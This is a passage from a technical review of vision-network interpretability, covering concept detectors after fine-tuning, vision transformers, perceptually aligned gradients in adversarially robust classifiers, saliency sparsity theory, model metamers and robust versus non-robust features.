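Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished network on new data, is a useful test here because the architecture and width do not change. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365 and a Places365 AlexNet on ImageNet. The number of unique object detectors fell at first and then kept rising in the network fine-tuned on Places365, while it slowly declined in the one fine-tuned on ImageNet. Both overall changes were in the direction expected from the new data.

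Just over half of the conv5 units kept their concept: 139 of 256 when going from ImageNet to Places365, and 135 of 256 in the other direction. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed in the first case by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| Similarity between the old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
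| No clear similarity | 8 |

One unit that detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, after its label changed to "white" and then "crystalline". Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which are common in pasture scenes. Fine-tuning thus seems to adapt existing features where possible, which may be why it reached almost the same accuracy as training from scratch in less time.

The experiment provides no baseline for the figure of about half. Some labels would probably have changed even if training had continued on the original pictures, because many units have scores close to the cut-off and a unit's best label can change when two concepts score almost equally.

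### Concept detectors and accuracy on other datasets

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the features of networks with more detectors are more useful for other tasks. They recorded the output of each network's last convolutional layer on three other datasets, two of scenes and one of objects, and trained a linear classifier on it. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to give higher accuracy.

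The supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, with the supervised ones ahead on both measures. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between the two kinds of training. Among the best networks, the ImageNet ResNet-152 gave the highest accuracy on some object datasets, although the Places365 ResNet-152 had more object detectors. Accuracy therefore also depends on how well the training data suit the new task.

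This correlation is compatible with the rotation test, in which a layer lost most of its detectors and almost none of its usefulness. Rotating every network in the comparison would remove most of the detectors but leave transfer accuracy unchanged, because a linear classifier can undo a rotation just as a network's own later layers can, using weights that are no larger overall. The correlation arises because training on varied, labelled pictures tends to produce both useful information and units that match objects. It does not show that matching single units to concepts makes the information more useful.

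### Vision transformers and large self-supervised models

The self-supervised AlexNets are far weaker than current models trained without class labels. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label units in four vision transformers with the same architecture: CLIP, DINOv2, a model trained on class labels, and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Each model has 12 blocks, and they labelled 768 units per block, keeping only those whose label scored above the average for their layer. This left 310 to 330 units in a typical layer.

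The first layers had fewer than 100 different concepts and the last about twice as many, although the number of labelled units hardly changed. Many units in the early layers shared labels, such as the 19 labelled "green" in the first layer of the supervised model. The vocabulary may explain some of this repetition, because the labels that appeared included only 45 words for colours but 449 for objects and machines.

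The supervised model tended to have the most concepts and the masked autoencoder the fewest. The masked autoencoder resembled the old self-supervised networks both in this and in having nearly half of its middle-layer units labelled as textures or materials. Not all self-supervised models share that pattern. DINOv2's last layer had a high share of units for animals, plants and other natural things, and a sharp rise in units for objects. These models differ in their training data as well as their tasks, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

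The supervised model's lead is also uncertain. DINOv2's labels fitted better on average, and Dorszewski and colleagues note that DINOv2 would have stood out for having more concepts if they had used the same cut-off for every model. The units they examined add their output to the transformer's residual stream, where Yamins and Nayebi's argument gives no reason to expect concepts to align with single units.

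Fine-tuning had a clearer effect. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers to distinguish 200 bird species or eight types of blood cell, the number of different concepts in late layers generally fell. This agrees with the AlexNet results, since a narrower task left fewer concepts in layers of the same width. For blood cells, more units responded to colours and textures and fewer to objects and activities. DINOv2 changed least on the birds, yet it was the most accurate of the three, at 87%.

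A study with human participants also favoured the supervised model. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, extracted features from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Participants studied pictures that activated a feature, and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median scores were:

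| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S, half as wide | Class labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 |

The wider of the two supervised models scored higher here, but participants' written descriptions fitted the features of both equally well. Colin and colleagues found that features confined to small regions of a picture were easier to locate. That may explain why DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did better than DINOv2. These results concern directions the autoencoders learned, so they do not measure how many single units match a concept.

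The older link between detectors and accuracy is harder to find in newer networks. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their scores and ImageNet accuracy, but they tested only six models, too few to rule one out. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automatically scored individual units in 835 models by how well the pictures that activate a unit identify other pictures that activate it. More accurate models had lower scores on average, and the same trend appeared during training. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) had already found no benefit from larger models or datasets in tests with people. These findings do not overturn the 2017 counts, because a network can gain detectors for more concepts while its average unit becomes harder to predict.

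## Gradients that follow visible features in robust networks

The input gradient of a standard network usually looks like noise when displayed as an image. In a network made robust by adversarial training, it often shows the outline of the object in the picture. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

As Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), researchers have used this phrase for several different observations. It helps to keep three apart:

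- **Maps that trace objects.** The gradient at a photograph is largest along the edges of the object or on its parts.
- **Perturbations that change the class visibly.** Following the gradient for many steps turns a picture of one class into something that people would assign to another.
- **Sparse maps.** A small share of the pixel values accounts for most of the gradient.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a gradient concentrated on a few scattered pixels is sparse but does not trace any object. Following every edge in a busy scene does trace objects, but the resulting gradient is not very sparse. Whether following the gradient visibly changes an image's class also depends on the gradients at all the intermediate images, which are not photographs.

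All three are properties of the whole classifier. The gradient of a class score $S$ combines the gradients of all the activations $a_k$ in a layer:

$$\nabla_x S = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k}\,\nabla_x a_k$$

The sum can follow visible features even if the single terms do not. For example, if the next layer undoes the random rotation that removed 80% of the unique detectors from AlexNet's conv5, the class scores stay the same, and so do their input gradients. We therefore cannot infer from aligned gradients that a network's units match concepts.

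### The discovery in adversarially trained networks

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a part of ImageNet merged into a few broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird". They displayed the gradient of the loss with no processing beyond clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The gradient followed edges and other visible features in robust networks but had no recognisable pattern in standard ones. Earlier researchers had needed extra processing to get recognisable images from standard networks.

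Their explanation was that adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes to pixels, as people do. They described these experiments as exploratory, and their evidence consisted of example images.

They also used projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the loss within a much larger limit than in training. For the ImageNet classes, they trained a ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 1 and then allowed changes of length 40. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel picture, a change of length 40 shifts each colour value by about 26 levels out of 255, while a change of length 1 shifts it by less than one level. The altered pictures often looked like members of another class when the network was robust, but like noisy copies of the original when it was standard.

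Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this effect to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They drew a random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to images of a class, then changed its pixels with PGD to lower the loss for that class. They needed neither a separate generator nor the smoothness constraints that feature visualisation usually requires.

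They compared the results with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on two common measures. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier assigns each generated picture to a class with high confidence and the pictures cover a variety of classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower values are better.

| ImageNet pictures | Inception Score | FID |
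|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

The FID is probably the fairer measure here, because the Inception Score rewards confident predictions. Santurkar and colleagues note that their generated pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often produce confident predictions in other classifiers too. The robust network classified only 45% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so a network can generate recognisable features of 1,000 classes without being especially accurate.

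A robust network may still rely on the wrong visible features. Santurkar and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, so that they could turn images of one animal into images of the other. One classifier trained with L∞ adversarial training relied on backgrounds instead of the animals, and the method then failed to produce a meaningful change. Aligned gradients can therefore show that a network relies on backgrounds, but they do not prevent it from doing so.

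### Smoothed networks and weak adversarial training

Adversarial training is not the only way to get these gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, coined the phrase and tested randomised smoothing. This method averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the picture:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+n)\big]$$

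One can prove that the smoothed network's answer is the same for every input within a certain distance of $x$. There is no such proof for large adversarially trained networks, so researchers can only test their robustness with known attacks.

Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with random noise, then smoothed it with $\sigma$ = 0.5. They estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies and again allowed changes of length 40. The altered pictures resembled the target classes but often lacked overall coherence. One generated solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. With $\sigma$ = 1, the method tended to produce a single object, while with $\sigma$ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the picture.

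This shows that training on adversarial images isn't necessary. But the experiment combined training on noisy images with averaging 20 gradients, which cancels some of their noise whatever the network has learned, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

Adversarial training also has a cost, because it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, asked whether much weaker training would be enough. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with five different L∞ limits:

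| Limit in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Under an attack of 4/255 | Under an attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

In every network trained with a limit above zero, the gradients resembled the original picture, and large perturbations often produced images that looked something like another class. This was also true of the network trained with a limit of 1/255, which was as accurate as the standard network but failed on over 95% of pictures under the strongest attack. A network's gradients can therefore change in this way even when its accuracy stays the same and it is not very robust.

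Besides judging the gradients by eye, Aggarwal and colleagues trained ResNet-50s to name bird species and then used the networks to estimate a box around each bird. With the weakest adversarial training, 77.9% of the boxes matched the human-drawn ones well enough to count as correct, compared with 60.4% for the standard network. Stronger training did not improve this further, and two stronger settings gave 74.6% and 69.9%. Accuracy in naming the species fell from 81.1% for the standard network to 78.7% for the weakest setting and 70.0% for the strongest.

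### Why L∞ attacks favour sparse gradients

The effect on sparsity is easiest to derive for a linear classifier, $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, whose gradient with respect to the input is its weights $w$. The correct label $y$ is +1 or −1, so the margin $m = y\,f(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. A common loss is $\max(0,\,1-m)$, which grows linearly as the margin falls below 1.

To lower the margin as much as possible, an L∞ attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\,\text{sign}(w_i)$. Each value then lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the worst possible margin is

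$$m - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = m - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The attack therefore adds exactly $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ to the loss for any picture whose margin is at most 1. Adversarial training penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, known as their L1 norm. Statisticians have long used this penalty to push unneeded weights to zero.

Consider a picture with four values, (0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the label +1. Two classifiers without a constant term give it the same margin, and their weights have the same overall length of 1:

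| Weights | Margin | Loss | Loss under an L∞ attack of 0.1 | Loss under an L2 attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The L∞ attack lowers the margin twice as much for the classifier that spreads its weights, because their L1 norm is 2 instead of 1. An L2 attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm of $w$, which is the same for both classifiers, so training against it doesn't favour the sparse weights. The difference under the L∞ attack grows with the size of the image. With 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, evenly spread weights have an L1 norm about 388 times that of a single weight with the same L2 norm.

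Tsipras and colleagues used another linear example to show why robustness can reduce accuracy. In their invented data, one feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only slightly related to the label. If there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

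An L∞ attack of 0.06 shifts the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of the classifier that relies on them falls to about 0.1%. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate. Its gradient is zero for every other feature, whereas the gradient of the weak-feature classifier, which is more accurate without an attack, is spread over 10,000 features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on these data without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

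### A theorem for two-layer networks

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument from linear classifiers to two-class networks with one layer of hidden ReLU units. The training objective adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One measures how far an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can push the network's output towards the wrong class on each training picture. The other is weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$.

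The theorem describes what happens as the number of training pictures $n$ and the number of hidden units grow without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. The rates have to fit together. One valid choice is $n$ hidden units and $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$, which for a million pictures means a million hidden units and a limit of 0.01. With L∞ attacks, the best solutions then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, the smallest value of

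$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\, p(x)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

More exactly, some subsequence of the solutions approaches such a classifier. Here $p(x)$ is how common each picture is, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$. The term $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the smallest weight penalty with which a network of any width could compute $f$. The first term is the average L1 norm of the input gradient, which takes the place of the L1 norm of the weights from the linear case. A network is almost linear over a very small distance, so the same attack has the same effect.

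The theorem thus concerns the choice between classifiers that are equally good at the task. Lunk and colleagues illustrated this with points in a plane. Inside a central square the labels were random, so no classifier could do better than any other there. Ordinary training produced a very winding boundary through the square. L∞ adversarial training produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where only one of the two gradient values is far from zero. L2 adversarial training also produced a simple boundary, but it ran roughly diagonally.

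Several conditions separate the theorem from ordinary practice:

- It covers one hidden layer and two classes.
- It concerns solutions at or very near the optimum, which actual training may not find.
- Weight decay has to shrink at the same rate as the attacks.
- The objective matches the original form of adversarial training only for particular losses, which do not include the usual cross-entropy loss.

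Lunk and colleagues therefore also tested deeper networks. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from five random starts for each L∞ limit, and examined existing ResNet-50s for ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the L1 norm of the gradient and increased the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold. Neither result alone proves sparsity, because both also occur if the whole gradient shrinks. Robust networks may well have smaller gradients overall, since they are less confident. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that robust networks are typically 60–70% confident on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks.

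Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem because it does not depend on the gradient's overall size. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ values, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

The sparsity measure is 0 for the evenly spread weights in the example with four values and 1 for the single weight. In two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. In the ResNets, it increased with the L∞ limit, and even small limits that hardly affected accuracy gave sparser gradients. Few gradient values were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means that most values are close to zero.

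L2 adversarial training did not increase Hoyer sparsity, and larger L2 limits reduced it somewhat, which agrees with the theory. But Tsipras and colleagues found that large perturbations made images resemble another class in L2-trained networks too, and Santurkar and colleagues used an L2-trained network to turn images of horses into images of zebras. Sparsity therefore cannot be the general reason why people recognise objects in the gradients of robust networks.

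### Robustness away from the data

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers L2 training. They treat photographs, which make up a tiny part of all possible grids of pixel values, as points on a curved surface, or manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than a picture has values. A small change to a photograph can then be split into a part along the surface, which leads to another plausible photograph, and a part at right angles to the surface, which leads away from anything that looks natural.

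If the gradient lies mostly along the surface, following it should produce natural-looking changes. Srinivas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the network being relatively insensitive to changes that lead off the surface. For small random noise $u$, the output changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. For the part of the noise that leads off the surface, only the matching part of the gradient counts:

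$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

If a gradient has a part of length 3 along the surface and a part of length 4 perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. If training shrinks only the perpendicular part, to length 1, its share falls to 10%.

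Adversarial training shrinks the part of the gradient that points off the surface more than the part along it, even though attacks can go in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the rest of the training objective causes this difference. The network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, so reducing it raises the classification loss. It needs no sensitivity off the surface, because no ordinary training pictures are there, so training can remove that part of the gradient without reducing accuracy.

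Once a network has little sensitivity left to changes that move an image off the surface, stronger robust training has to reduce its sensitivity to changes along the surface. Excessive robust training should therefore lower accuracy and make the gradients less aligned again.

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with L2 adversarial training, randomised smoothing or a penalty on the length of the gradient. They used an autoencoder to estimate the directions along the surface, then measured how much each classifier's output changed when noise moved a picture along the surface or off it. To measure alignment rather than judge it by eye, they compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which small changes would make a picture more probable. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, which is based on AlexNet's activations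 and agrees well with human judgements.

The results followed the prediction for all three training methods. Standard networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it. Stronger robust training reduced sensitivity off the surface, left sensitivity along it roughly constant, and increased alignment. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the surface also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and alignment declined. Networks trained on small ImageNet pictures also became less aligned when excessively robust.

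Alignment rose gradually, so no sharp threshold separates networks with aligned gradients from those without. This fits Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that even weak adversarial training has a visible effect.

A weakness of the alignment measure is that the diffusion model estimates what would make the whole picture, including the background, more probable for its class, whereas an ideal classifier would ignore any background unrelated to the class. Srinivas and colleagues prove this about the ideal classifier and acknowledge that the diffusion model only approximates it. They support the claim that robust training makes networks insensitive off the surface with their argument about the objective and their measurements, but they do not prove it.

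The off-manifold account is hard to combine with the theorem of Lunk and colleagues, because the theorem assumes that pictures of at least one class can occur everywhere in the input space, while Srinivas and colleagues assume that pictures occupy only a thin surface. The second assumption seems more realistic for photographs. For now, the theorem better explains why L∞ training makes gradients sparse, and the off-manifold account better explains why people recognise what the gradients show. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites this account as a reason for using robust networks to find realistic changes to a picture that would alter its classification.

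### Training for aligned gradients

If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without using any attacked pictures. They added a term to the ordinary loss that compares the gradient of each class score $f_c$ with a target direction $g(x,c)$:

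$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine depends only on direction, so the term does not directly penalise large gradients. Ganz and colleagues tried several targets. The simplest pointed from the current picture towards either one fixed picture of class $c$ or the average of all pictures of that class. A more principled target came from a diffusion model. They took the direction that makes the picture more probable as a member of class $c$ and subtracted the direction that makes it more probable in general, which leaves the direction that makes class $c$ more probable.

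They tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks:

| Training | Ordinary pictures | L2 attack of 0.5 | L∞ attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
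| L2 adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All the targets produced considerable robustness but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 12 to 15 percentage points. Increasing $\lambda$ strengthened both alignment and robustness. On STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures, the diffusion targets gave better results than L2 adversarial training, with accuracies of 74.8% against 55.0% on ordinary pictures and 66.0% against 46.0% under L2 attacks.

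The link therefore runs in both directions, at least in these experiments. It is less clear that these gradients make networks robust because they are meaningful to people. Training gradients to always point towards the same photograph of a cat, a crude guide to what makes a picture more cat-like, gave almost as much protection against L2 attacks as using the class average. Any target that varies smoothly from picture to picture may make the network respond more evenly to small changes. Training networks towards gradients that are just as smooth but look meaningless would test this.

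Aggarwal and colleagues' results also show that gradient alignment and robustness are only loosely related. Their network trained with a perturbation limit of 1/255 had gradients that looked aligned, but an attack of 8/255 defeated it almost completely.

### From meaningful to faithful

A gradient can look meaningful without showing which pixels the network used. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses robust classifiers to guide image generation, cites a proof that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, one can add the same function $h(x)$ to every class score. This changes the gradient of each score by $\nabla h(x)$ but leaves the probabilities the same, because they depend only on differences between scores. A suitable choice of $h$ could make the gradient of a score show almost any pattern.

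The reason given there for preferring robust classifiers is that adversarial training uses the network's own gradients and so prevents such manipulation. This is true of the loss gradient but not of the gradient of a single class score. Adding $h(x)$ to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even for attacked pictures, so adversarial training cannot rule it out. The appearance of a gradient is therefore not enough, and we need to test whether the highlighted pixels matter.

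Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, devised a test of whether the gradient highlights useful pixels. They ranked the pixels in each picture by gradient size and made two new datasets. One kept only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each picture and the other only the bottom $k$ per cent, with all other pixels set to zero. They then trained a new network on each dataset and compared the two accuracies. If the gradient does highlight useful pixels, the network trained on the top pixels should do better.

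For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest whenever $k$ was below 40, so the gradients were a poorer guide than a random ranking. For robust ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were generally more useful, and the difference grew with the perturbation limit used in adversarial training. A small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers also passed the test at every $k$, even though its training was standard.

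The test measures how useful the pixels are to a newly trained network, but the original network may have relied on different pixels. The pattern of deleted pixels could also reveal the class. For example, if a robust network's gradient traces a bird, the remaining pixels form the outline of a bird.

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the right answer is known. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that gives no information about the class. The digit appears at the top or bottom at random. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their answers, so both kinds of network relied on the digit.

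Their gradients still differed, highlighting both blocks in standard networks but only the digit in robust ones. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of standard networks also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the gradient for one picture also marks places where useful features appear in other pictures.

They proved that this can happen in a simplified version with very wide two-layer networks. Suppose a picture has ten positions, and the informative value appears in one of the first five. An optimal standard network can have equally large gradients at all five of those positions and zero gradient at the other five. In an experiment on this setup, standard and robust networks both classified every picture correctly, but only the robust network's gradient singled out the position that contained the information.

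The standard network's gradient correctly shows how the score would change if part of a digit appeared in the other block. But reading it as a map of the evidence in the present picture is a mistake. Adversarial training makes that reading safer, although Shah and colleagues left open how it suppresses the leakage.

### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Even a faithful gradient describes only how a network responds to small changes around one picture. A network may ignore large differences that are obvious to people. Suppose a dog classifier responds to fur but not to how the parts of the animal fit together. Its gradient at a photograph of a dog would trace the furry body and look sensible, but a jumble of furry patches could produce the same response.

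Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated model metamers, which are artificial pictures that produce nearly the same activations as a natural picture at a chosen layer. They started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the activations matched. All later layers then match as well, so the network gives both pictures the same class, but earlier layers may still respond differently.

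People then sorted natural pictures and metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore when they recognise objects, people should have recognised its metamers as well as the originals. For ten networks with ordinary training, people recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and their accuracy on those from the last layers was close to chance, about 6%. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them just like the photographs. The results were similar for networks trained without labels.

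Changes to training or architecture made some metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training helped most, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which reviews these experiments. But in every network that Feather and colleagues tested, people recognised metamers from late layers much less often than natural pictures. Some changes made metamers more recognisable without making the network more robust to attacks, so robustness does not fully explain the improvement.

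A robust network's gradients around a photograph can follow its visible features, even though the network gives the same response to the photograph as to a metamer, a picture that people cannot recognise. This is possible because adversarial training controls the network's responses within a small distance of the training pictures, while a metamer can be very far from any of them.

Feather and colleagues also found that people recognised a network's metamers best when other networks recognised them too. This suggests that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks don't ignore and that the task doesn't require it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but metamers that matched several networks at once could look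 natural, whether the networks were standard or robust.

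## What units in robust networks respond to

A classifier can have gradients that follow visible features even if none of its units match a concept. The case that adversarial training also makes single units interpretable needs a longer argument:

1. Robust networks have to rely on features that survive small changes to a picture.
2. Changing pixels to activate one of their units therefore produces a recognisable image, without the constraints that feature visualisation usually needs.
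3. This image shows what the unit responds to.
4. The units of robust networks therefore stand for human concepts.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. The third is doubtful for any network, and the fourth conflicts with counts of the concepts that robust units match.

### Features that survive small changes

For Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change to each picture:

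$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label. If an attack can lower the first feature's correlation by 0.2 on average, 0.3 remains and the feature is robust. If an attack can lower the second feature's correlation by 0.8, it falls to −0.3, so under attack the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training treats the two features alike, while adversarial training penalises reliance on the second.

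Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets to show that both kinds exist in real pictures. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they started from an unrelated picture and changed its pixels until a robust network's penultimate layer, the last before the class scores, responded as it did to the original. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. It classified the original test pictures well and was considerably resistant to attacks, although it had not been trained on any. When they made the pictures with a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

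They also built sets whose labels looked wrong. They altered each picture slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, and gave it that class as its label. A person would see a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Networks trained on these pictures had the following accuracies on unaltered test pictures:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
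| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that learns the visible features will call real dogs cats. The network instead reached 43.7% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%, so it learned a good deal from changes people can hardly see.

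Later work disputes what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* allows for attacks that use no feature of the data, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard for usefulness, under which a network should be able to learn good representations from non-robust features alone if they are as useful as natural ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them less strange than the wrongly labelled pictures suggest.

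A robust feature need not be a human concept, because the definition doesn't refer to people. The average brightness of the left half of a picture is an example. In a 224 × 224 pixel picture, a change within an L2 limit of 3 shifts this average by less than three levels out of 255. The feature is also useful for telling beaches from bedrooms if beaches are brighter.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. For instance, smoothing a feature visualisation may hide patterns that the network uses. On this view, a better picture of the units would require different training as well as a different visualisation method.

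### Images made from single units

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, made such images from the penultimate layer of ResNet-50s. From a starting image $x_0$, they looked for the change that most increased the activation $R_i$ of unit $i$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; R_i(x_0+\delta)$$

The researchers searched without any of the usual constraints. In standard networks, the resulting image often still resembled the starting image, with no meaningful pattern added. In robust networks, it usually contained something recognisable, and each unit produced the same kind of pattern whether the search began from a photograph or from noise. Stopping the search early added the unit's pattern to the original photograph, such as stripes for one unit and red limbs for another.

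Engstrom and colleagues also compared the images with each unit's natural exemplars and found the same concepts in both, though they judged the match by eye. This check matters because the exemplars are real photographs that the search did not produce.

Other researchers have obtained similar images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that adversarial training with a single attack step, which takes less computation than seven-step training, also produces units with distinct patterns, though the patterns are slightly less complex.

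*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) studied small networks in which one part opens and closes gates and another computes the answer through the open ones. The researchers generated images that reproduced the gates' typical state for each class of handwritten digits or clothing. The images from robust networks showed sharper features of the class. This result is about whole patterns of gates, so it is only indirect evidence about single units.

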